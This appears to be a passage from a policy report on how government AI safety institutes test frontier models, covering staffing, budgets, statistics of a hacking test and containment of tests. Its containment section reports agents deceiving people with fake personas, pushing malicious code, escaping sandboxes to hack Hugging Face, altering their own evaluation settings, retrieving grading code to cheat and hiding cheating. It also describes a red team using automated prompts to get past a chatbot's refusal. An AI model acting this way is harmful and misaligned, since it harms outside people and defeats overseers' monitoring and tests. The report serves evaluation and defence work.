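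With these skills an agency can check a developer's score on any model it can query. But it still depends on other people's tests, which become less useful as models improve. By May 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises, so the set could no longer measure how much better a new model was. AISI reported that it had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Building a replacement requires security specialists who can invent harder tasks and others who will spend a day or more attempting them.

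Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that useful assessments probably now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. For example, a model that beats a tired night shift might lose to a specialist team.

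In biology, judging a model's answers is often the hard part. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience. The person hired will help design tests and identify where a model's output is scientifically meaningful and where it merely sounds plausible. A laboratory procedure can read well but leave out the step at which most attempts fail, and a software engineer would not notice the omission.

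Elicitation takes different skills again, including a sense, learned through experience, of where extra effort is likely to reveal something. UK AISI's researchers used three simple techniques. They gave models much larger token budgets, replaced the early part of long runs with a summary so that the models didn't fill their context windows, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, though the researchers used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.

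In cybersecurity, models' scores are usually still rising when they reach the token limit. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also scored higher than older ones when given large budgets, so an agency that tests only with small budgets will underestimate how fast models are progressing. A government may want results at both large and small budgets, to estimate what a well-funded attacker could do and what almost anyone could do.

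UK AISI has a separate team for judging safeguards, and sought engineers and scientists for it in September 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Misuse Red Team*). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. This showed that the safeguard could fail, but a microbiologist would be needed to judge whether the recipe would have worked.

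An agency can leave the study of a model's internals until last, because developers seldom give outsiders the necessary access. Even UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models, according to The New York Times. The institute still looks for people with interpretability experience, including for its chemistry and biology team (*Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*). These specialists can practise on open-weight models until a developer grants deeper access.

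Whether someone needs clearance depends more on the material they handle than on how difficult the work is. Someone can study the internals of an open-weight model without clearance, while a virologist who helps design tests about dangerous pathogens may need a very thorough check. UK AISI requires clearance for many roles. Even a programme manager in its cyber team must pass the Security Check (SC), for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, according to its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The virologist must also pass Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten years' residence. The institute reserved one engineering post in chemistry and biology for British nationals, according to a listing on the Effective Altruism website.

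These rules shrink an already small pool of candidates. They still allow some foreigners, such as the American who leads the red team that extracted the anthrax recipe. But an agency that needs a cleared virologist next month can't get one with money alone, so it has to start vetting people before it knows which model they will test.

### Reading one result: three attempts in ten

UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview required several of these skills. Security specialists had to build The Last Ones, the simulated company network, and estimate how long a person would need to take it over. Engineers had to keep the model working through runs of up to 100 million tokens. Someone then had to interpret the results and identify their limits.

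The testers told the model to attack, so the result shows what the model can do when directed to. It doesn't show whether the model would attack on its own initiative. In tests of this kind, the software reports to the model whether it has completed the attack but gives no credit for partial progress. The testers made ten attempts. The model was still getting further as it approached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

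Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The three complete attempts account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only slightly further than the older model usually did, and the important change was that it sometimes completed the attack.

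A modest improvement in reliability can cause a jump like this. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets one try at each and succeeds 90% of the time. It will complete the attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). If its success rate at each step rises to 96.3%, it will complete about 30%. This is only an illustration, since real attacks allow second tries and some steps are harder than others. But it shows why a government that tracks single skills may be surprised by what a model can do when it combines them.

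Luck could also have greatly affected a result of three successes in ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate on this network runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower limit, 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and at the upper limit, 65.2%, it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent.

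For a minister deciding whether to warn companies, the width of the interval matters less than it seems, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 7%, ten attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and at 30% they give a 97% chance. At either rate, the sensible advice is to install updates and restrict who can log in to what.

The interval matters much more when comparing models. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the first version, but the interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the first version's. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed the second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version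 never did, which is further evidence of improvement. GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos version by completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That doesn't establish that it was as good, since either model's true rate could be several times the other's.

More attempts would help, but the institute would need about 80 of them, using up to 8 billion tokens, to estimate a success rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points.

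The test network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders, so more attempts on it would not show how the model would fare against them. The AI Security Institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. A confidence interval calculated from attempts on one network also doesn't account for how results would differ on other networks.

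The first version's failure at Cooling Tower is even easier to misread. The model got stuck in the ordinary office IT that stands between an attacker and the industrial equipment, so the test gave little information about how well it could attack industrial controls. Because the simulation centres on that equipment, a minister might conclude that power stations were safe from the model, and the institute warned against reading the failure that way.

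An adviser could tell the minister that this model, once inside a small, poorly protected network, can sometimes take it over without human help. The adviser should add that the success rate is very uncertain and that nobody has tested the model against a competent security team. The minister could act on that advice the same day, but should not tell parliament that 30% of attacks on the country's companies would succeed.

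### What the institutes have to spend

UK AISI published these findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. An agency that has to hire staff or build a network first can't work at that speed, so a standing team is worth paying for even in months when no important model appears.

The table gives figures from 2026. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Computing power | Technical pay |
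|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 |
| CAISI | About $15 million | – | – | Up to about $195,000 on the general scale |
| AI Office | – | More than 125 in all roles | – | – |
| DE-AISI (proposals) | €60 million to at least €75 million | – | – | Outside public pay scales |

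The British figures for budget, staff and computing come from the AI Security Institute. The £1.5 billion is the value of national computing programmes on which the institute has priority, not money it can spend. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period that the additional £120 million covers. If the period is three years, the money would raise the annual budget by £40 million, to £106 million.

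Sources give different budgets for CAISI because they count different things. Congress allocated the centre $10 million of the $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Institute for Progress gets about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government loan that covers two years. UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, nearly six times the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISI.

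CAISI can do more than its budget suggests, because the NSA and the national laboratories employ many of the specialists it calls on. But it still needs its own people to run tests and interpret the results. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that the centre would need at least $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it. The larger budget allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, nearly twice the $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. The think tank is arguing for more funding for the centre, so its estimates deserve some caution, but the larger one is close to what Britain already spends.

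There is some political support for an increase. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration then requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, though it prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview. A bipartisan draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

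The AI Office's headcount is a poor guide to how much testing it can do, because only one of its six units deals with AI safety and the Office can also appoint outside experts.

Bitkom has proposed €100 million for DE-AISI's first two years and €75 million a year after that. Lower annual funding at the start makes sense because a new institute can't hire 100 specialists in its first months. Pralle and colleagues observe that most German proposals are close to the British budget.

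### Why pay rules matter

Most of this money pays for staff. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 such employees, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. In the institute's model, computing adds only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads.

Governments compete for these people with the companies they test. The New York Times reports that many of UK AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. The institute can't match such offers, but it pays far more than an ordinary civil service salary by adding a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, according to the advertisement for the programme manager. The government's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base, so the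 allowance costs it less than an equivalent rise in salary would.

The American pay ceiling is similar. The top of the general federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly £145,000 at May 2026 exchange rates. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI will have to pay team leaders more than that, and it can do so under special hiring powers.

UK AISI has filled more than 100 technical posts, even though recruits take a pay cut. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Short stays bring in recent knowledge of how the companies work, but the person who built a test may have left by the time the next model arrives. Staff who come from a developer, or hope to join one, have conflicts of interest that an agency must manage. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company's value has since risen from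 about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion, so few governments could now expect many people to do the same.

A British-style allowance is harder to offer in Germany, where the *Besserstellungsverbot* (prohibition on preferential treatment) bars bodies that receive federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom wants DE-AISI to pay salaries outside the public scales to attract people who can deal with Anthropic or OpenAI as equals, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45% since 2023, according to a report by the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues.

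### The case for a state-owned company

Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up DE-AISI as a GmbH (a limited liability company) owned solely by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. SPRIND is a GmbH with its own statute, passed in 2023, because the government wanted it to recruit people and award money as quickly as private competitors.

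Setting up the institute as a company would help with pay because public-sector collective agreements would not bind it in the same way as a federal authority. The institute would still need an exemption from the prohibition on preferential treatment. SPRIND's statute lets SPRIND decide to pay more where there are compelling reasons, so it can make a candidate a binding offer without first asking a ministry.

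A special statute could also relax the annual budget rules. SPRIND may carry 30% of its yearly federal allocation into later years and redirect it within its approved purposes. If DE-AISI received €75 million on the same terms, it could carry over €22.5 million. An ordinary authority that set aside €2 million to test a model in November might lose the money at the end of the year if the developer postponed the release until February. A company with SPRIND's rights could spend it in February, or use it to test a different model that turned out to be more dangerous.

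Under company law, the government, as sole shareholder, could appoint the institute's director, issue instructions and demand information. That answers the objection that a company would escape democratic control, but it also means the legal form would not protect the institute from political pressure. A minister might tell it to stop publishing, as American officials told CAISI.

The strongest objection to the company form is that it does little by itself. Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that its advantages depend on the statute, above all on the pay exemption and on how much of its budget the institute may carry over. Parliament has already given some non-university research institutions similar budget rights. Britain built the leading institute of this kind inside a government department by allowing it to pay the technical allowance. A German authority with the same exemptions might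 do as well as a company, though Pralle and colleagues leave open whether public law would permit those exemptions.

The institute therefore most needs a law that lets it pay competitive salaries and move money between years. A GmbH could save drafting time because SPRIND provides a tested template. Until the government chooses a legal form, the institute can recruit from frontier developers but can't tell candidates who the employer will be or what the job will pay in two years.

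### Whether smaller states need their own testers

Few countries will spend £66 million a year on this, and most have good reasons not to. If twenty governments each tried to hire a red team, they would bid against one another for the same few hundred people and run many of the same tests. UK AISI publishes much of what it learns, and anyone can download its software.

Even the largest institutes buy in expertise. UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial. Irregular, a private evaluator, took part in the research on multi-step attacks that introduced The Last Ones. A smaller country could leave nearly all the testing to others.

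A partner can lose access to a model, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A country that relied on British results had no independent assessment of that model from Britain before its launch. This is a good reason to have several partners but a weak reason for a small country to build its own team, because Anthropic would hardly have given Mythos 5.1 to a new ten-person institute after leaving out the most experienced one in Europe.

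A better argument for having some staff is that partners have little reason to test software used only in another country. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times.

Private evaluators can fill some of these gaps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, for example, tests models on complete attack scenarios, because a model that does well on separate tasks often fails when it has to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Hiring such a company would save a government years of work. But the company would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and several evaluators earn money from the developers they assess. A government also can't give its classified questions to a contractor whose staff lack clearance.

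Commissioned research can be slow. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than three months later. The trial remains useful for its method and as a baseline, but in April a minister could not have used it to learn what the newest model could do for a novice.

Above all, a government needs enough expertise to specify an evaluation and check that the contractor carried it out properly. Its staff must set the token budget, the number of attempts and the comparison, and notice if the contractor tested an outdated version of the model. A government with no experts of its own could pay for ten attempts, be told that the model succeeded in three, and mistake 30% for a precise estimate of its success rate.

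This suggests that most countries should keep a small permanent team and buy or borrow other expertise. Ten people could cover cybersecurity, machine-learning engineering and statistics, with a biologist on call from the public health service. At the American rates used by the Institute for Progress, the ten would cost about $3.5 million a year, excluding computing and contracts. They could question developers, read a partner's transcripts, rerun published tests on open-weight models, and try those models on copies of the country's own systems. The team could not maintain a large simulated network with live defenders or run a red team against every new safeguard.

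Neighbouring countries could share that more expensive work. A joint team would suit building tests, since a simulated network is as useful to five governments as to one. It would work less well for classified subjects, because each government would have to accept the others' vetting. It would also work less well for tests on national systems that a government would rather not describe to its neighbours.

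Germany is large enough to build most of this itself, and the budgets under discussion would pay for it. Meanwhile, DE-AISI should first recruit people who can read a British or French result, see which numbers are missing, and ask for them.

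## How to keep a test of a dangerous model contained

An agency that tests a frontier model has to make sure that the test harms nobody. In a hacking test, testers tell the model to attack a target. They often switch off the filters that block attacks, supply hacking tools and let the model work for hours. Some also connect it to the internet, because a human attacker would have a connection. Testers also hold things worth stealing, such as logins for an unreleased model, secret test questions and records of attacks that worked.

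Hurel and colleagues note that access can lead to harm when someone exploits it on purpose, when staff make a mistake, or when the model does something its developer did not intend. They focus on thieves and careless staff and largely set aside the model's own behaviour. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had each disclosed tests in which models acted against real people or organisations.

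### What happened at UK AISI in July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an older simulated network with a new one. The institute ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the institute's other systems. But the institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both choices were common in frontier testing at the time.

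Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts.

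In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and the agent then used a false account to try to discredit Demir, according to SC Media. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

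Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but nobody had told them not to, because the institute had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

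The institute already had evidence that models would break rules. On 22 July, three days before the first unauthorised action, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models that cheated in the institute's hacking tests would not admit it when asked. UK AISI later acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

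On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was still as much as three days after the first unauthorised action, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

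The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

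### What the replays showed

If the agent had mistaken real people for characters in a test, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it had, by replaying the scenario in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

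Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). An honest mistake therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning could let an attack continue because they accept an invalid but innocent-sounding explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

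Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness was the main cause, the newer models might behave worse in a setting they believed was real. An agency can't settle that question before every test, so its test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

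### When developers' own tests fail

Developers know their models better than any agency does, but they have failed to contain them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, calls this the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test and hacking another company.

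METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. CNAS writes that the models attacked in order to cheat on the test. METR describes the motive slightly differently, writing that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The company noticed suspicious activity that day, halted its hacking tests, and connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack a day later.

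Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in an outside partner's environment. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's initial count of three incidents across six runs, out of 141,006 that might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500, so a tester could run thousands of attempts without seeing the problem. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. To look for more, it had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

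These failures call for different remedies. OpenAI's isolation was too weak to contain its models, while Anthropic's partner ran tests that were supposed to be offline but were not. UK AISI knew its agents were online but underestimated what they would do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving its models partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cautions that companies' reports about their own incidents don't establish what caused them.

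### The unauthorised access to Mythos in April

People can also reach a restricted model without permission. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, claims emerged that outsiders had used the model through a vendor's environment. *Global AI Incident Tracker* (2026), a news aggregator, said in late April that Anthropic was investigating, and linked the alleged access to users of Discord, a chat service. It remains unclear how any outsiders got in, what they did with the model and what the investigation found.

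Better-documented cases show how an outside partner can expose a company's information. Hurel and colleagues cite an attack, reported in August 2025, on companies that had connected an outside firm's chatbot to their Salesforce customer records. The attackers stole the chatbot's digital keys and used them to take large amounts of data. The study also mentions a contractor that left guidance for training Anthropic's models in a folder anyone could open, though there was no evidence of misuse.

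Even a small risk per recipient adds up. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. With 50 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing when it began, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50), if the risks are independent. The 1% is an assumption, and contractors could make the number of entry points much larger than 50. A government testing body adds one more recipient, but it may hold a version with fewer safeguards, so a break-in there could do more damage.

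### Who is responsible for containment

The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues divides security controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures. It makes the developer responsible for all the technical measures and treats nearly all the others as a joint responsibility, with none left to the evaluator alone. This division works when the developer hosts both the model and the test. But at UK AISI the agents' tools and internet connection were in the institute's own research environment, so a developer could cut off access to its model but couldn't close the internet connection.

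The table summarises the study's division and adapts it to an agency that runs agents on its own systems.

| Control | Division in the RUSI study | If the agency hosts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Developer | Agency |
| Limited permissions | Developer | Agency for tools and network; developer for the model |
| Live monitoring | Mostly joint | Agency for the agent's actions; developer for queries to the model |
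| Time-limited credentials | Developer, with joint checks | Each for its own systems |
| Staff vetting | Joint | Joint |
| Stop procedure | Covers ending access, not stopping a run | Each must be able to stop the run alone |
| Incident reporting | Joint | Joint |
| Outside review | Joint | Joint |

### Before the run: isolation and permissions

Isolation determines what an agent can reach. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends blocking all network traffic except to listed destinations. The block has to operate outside the computers the agent controls, or an agent that takes over its machine could remove it. Local stores of downloadable software must also be secured, because an agent might escape through them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* adds that operators should list every route out of the environment and test each one before the run. Such a check might have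 revealed the open connection in the tests by Anthropic's partner.

Isolation reduces a test's realism more than any other control does. Real attackers look things up, download tools and deceive people, so a model that can do none of this may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers can recover some realism by supplying tools in advance, copying useful websites into the sandbox and having other models play the people an attacker would deceive. But the model being tested may detect flaws in the imitation and behave differently.

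A sandbox can also reveal who built it to the agent being tested. In an experiment that UK AISI (2026) described in April, an open-source agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though the institute had taken initial steps to prevent this. An agent that works out it is inside a testing institute may behave better than it otherwise would, which would distort the result even if nothing escaped.

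With limited permissions, the agent gets only the files, tools and logins that the task requires. If the test involves stealing passwords, testers can plant fake ones, including some that set off an alarm when used. Convincing fakes make the test only slightly less realistic. However, removing too many tools can make a hard task impossible, and UK AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Testers therefore need to check that the intended solution still works under the restrictions.

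Clear instructions help but can't replace these barriers. In UK AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit rule against internet access made attacks on outsiders much rarer, but an agency that ran the test with that rule 1,000 times would still expect about four attacks. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

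### During the run: monitoring and stopping

In live monitoring, software and staff check the agents' actions as they happen. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends judging actions and their effects, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The monitor should also compare separate runs. Agents at both UK AISI and OpenAI passed information to one another, a pattern that a monitor looking at one run at a time could have missed.

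*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) places the monitoring outside the sandbox but inside a second, outer barrier. It also recommends keeping the monitor's findings from the agents so that they can't learn from its warnings. Silent monitoring reduces the test's realism only slightly until someone intervenes. If an agency hides its queries from the developer to protect secret test questions, it has to do more of the monitoring itself.

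Testers should decide in advance which actions will end a run. Otherwise they may be tempted to let a suspicious run continue to see what the agent does next. Someone also needs the authority to stop a test at a weekend, since the unauthorised activity at UK AISI began on a Saturday and came to light on a Tuesday. Under the Australian guidance, operators should test emergency shutdowns beforehand. The stop mechanism must use accounts and computers that the agent can't reach. This looks more necessary now that OpenAI's agents have changed the settings of their own evaluation.

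If testers stop a run when the model goes out of scope, they won't learn whether it would have completed the task by legitimate means. Counting that run as a failure would understate the model's ability, so the agency should report it separately. Stopping a run because of a false alarm is also expensive when a single attempt can use 100 million tokens.

### Credentials and staff

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give people or programs access. Time-limited credentials expire automatically, so a forgotten account doesn't stay open after the test. Hurel and colleagues also recommend physical security keys and regular checks for dormant accounts. These measures barely make the test less realistic, though a long test may fail if its credentials expire halfway through. Expiry also gives the developer more control over later work, because an agency that wants to repeat a disputed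 test has to ask for access again.

Vetting reduces the risk that someone on the team will steal or leak a model. It doesn't protect against an outsider with a stolen password, a misconfigured network or an agent that acts outside the test's scope. It can also make tests less realistic. If the only person who knows how to attack a type of industrial equipment can't get clearance, the agency may have to leave that equipment out of the test.

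### Reporting and outside review

UK AISI published its account a week after the alert. It had already notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. An agency can do this only if it has kept records of network traffic and everything the agent did. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reports that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events.

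The agreement should set out reporting duties before testing starts. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and protecting evaluators who act in good faith from liability. *Safe AI Evaluation* also points to joint guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Publishing details of an incident can make later tests less realistic, because new models may learn about the scenario in training and recognise it. The agency can reduce this problem by publishing its conclusions promptly and withholding the exact test setup.

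An outside reviewer can find mistakes that the people who built a test have stopped noticing. UK AISI and Anthropic both planned independent reviews by METR after their incidents. A review before testing would be more useful to potential victims, and Hurel and colleagues propose assessing an evaluator's security before it receives access. Developers need similar checks, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside the companies examine what internal agents can reach and whether the restrictions hold. It notes that Anthropic reports putting only some of its internal agents in sandboxes.

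A review of the containment doesn't have to make a test less realistic, but the reviewer is one more party that could leak secrets. Reviewers can do much of their work using the network settings, permissions and logs, without access to the model.

There is no binding standard for such reviews yet. UK AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) to help developers agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards, but said it did not want to impose requirements. After its own incident, the institute would be more persuasive if it let outsiders check its test environments against the practices it recommends.

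### When a classified facility helps

A classified facility has cleared staff, guarded computers and a network approved for secret material, usually with no connection to the public internet. Agents in such a facility could not have contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. It is also the right place for tests with classified questions, such as those on nuclear weapons.

A model can run on a disconnected network only if the developer installs a copy of its weights there. The agency then has to protect that copy from foreign intelligence services that would like to steal it, and the developer can no longer cut off access remotely. If the facility has fewer suitable computers than the developer, testers may have to make fewer attempts or use smaller token budgets, which makes a negative result less convincing.

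Secrecy also excludes outside reviewers, foreign partners and any of the developer's engineers who lack clearance. A hacking test on a simulated company network doesn't use secret questions, so a well-isolated unclassified laboratory offers much of the same protection with fewer of these problems. An agency could run most of its tests there and reserve the classified facility for the secret questions and the few people who need to see the answers.

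## Who should be allowed to hold dangerous models

An organisation can hold a dangerous model in three ways. It can test the model under supervision, use it regularly to defend its own systems, or possess the weights. A good reason for allowing one of these often doesn't justify allowing the next.

In supervised testing, an agency gets access to a model for a limited time to answer a defined question, such as whether the model can take over a company network. The model normally stays on the developer's servers. Once the agency has its answer, it has no further claim to access until there is a new version.

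Regular defensive use has no such end point. A bank that scans its payment software in June has to scan it again after the next update. But the bank needs a list of flaws and repairs, which it can get without putting its own questions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a service that works this way. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. This still carries some risk, because a precise description of a flaw helps an attacker exploit it. The risk depends largely on whether the service can verify that customers own the code they submit.

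An organisation might want a model's weights because it fears losing access or needs secrecy. For a hospital network that wants its software checked, neither reason is strong enough to justify handing over weights that the developer can never take back.

RUSI instead sorts access by recipient (governments, independent evaluators and defenders). That helps in drafting rules, but one recipient can need access for several purposes. The BSI might test a new model for a month, use it to scan federal software all year, and never need the weights.

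### How Anthropic selects partners

Anthropic decides who joins Project Glasswing. Its position in the spring, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, was "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now". The first group of about 50 organisations included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026).

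On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion as how much damage an attack on an organisation's code could do. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. The announcement doesn't set out those requirements, explain how Anthropic made the estimates, or offer rejected applicants an appeal.

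The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The newspaper also named NATO as a recipient, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The US government has played a growing part in choosing who gets access. Anthropic worked with it before the June expansion. After the export controls later that month, officials let more than 100 American companies and institutions have Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). By August, Anthropic described further growth of the programme as a collaboration with the government. No public document explains who decides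 when the two disagree.

Anthropic now also takes applications for access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. According to the product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can get access through separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. The page does not include the number of approved organisations or their countries. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' inputs and the models' outputs for 30 days to check for misuse. A public agency that wants to scan a tax system's source code therefore has to decide whether it can accept Anthropic storing that data.

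### How OpenAI selects users

OpenAI lets a wider range of people apply for access. In April it was adding tiers to a programme that gave users more powerful tools as they completed more identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products.

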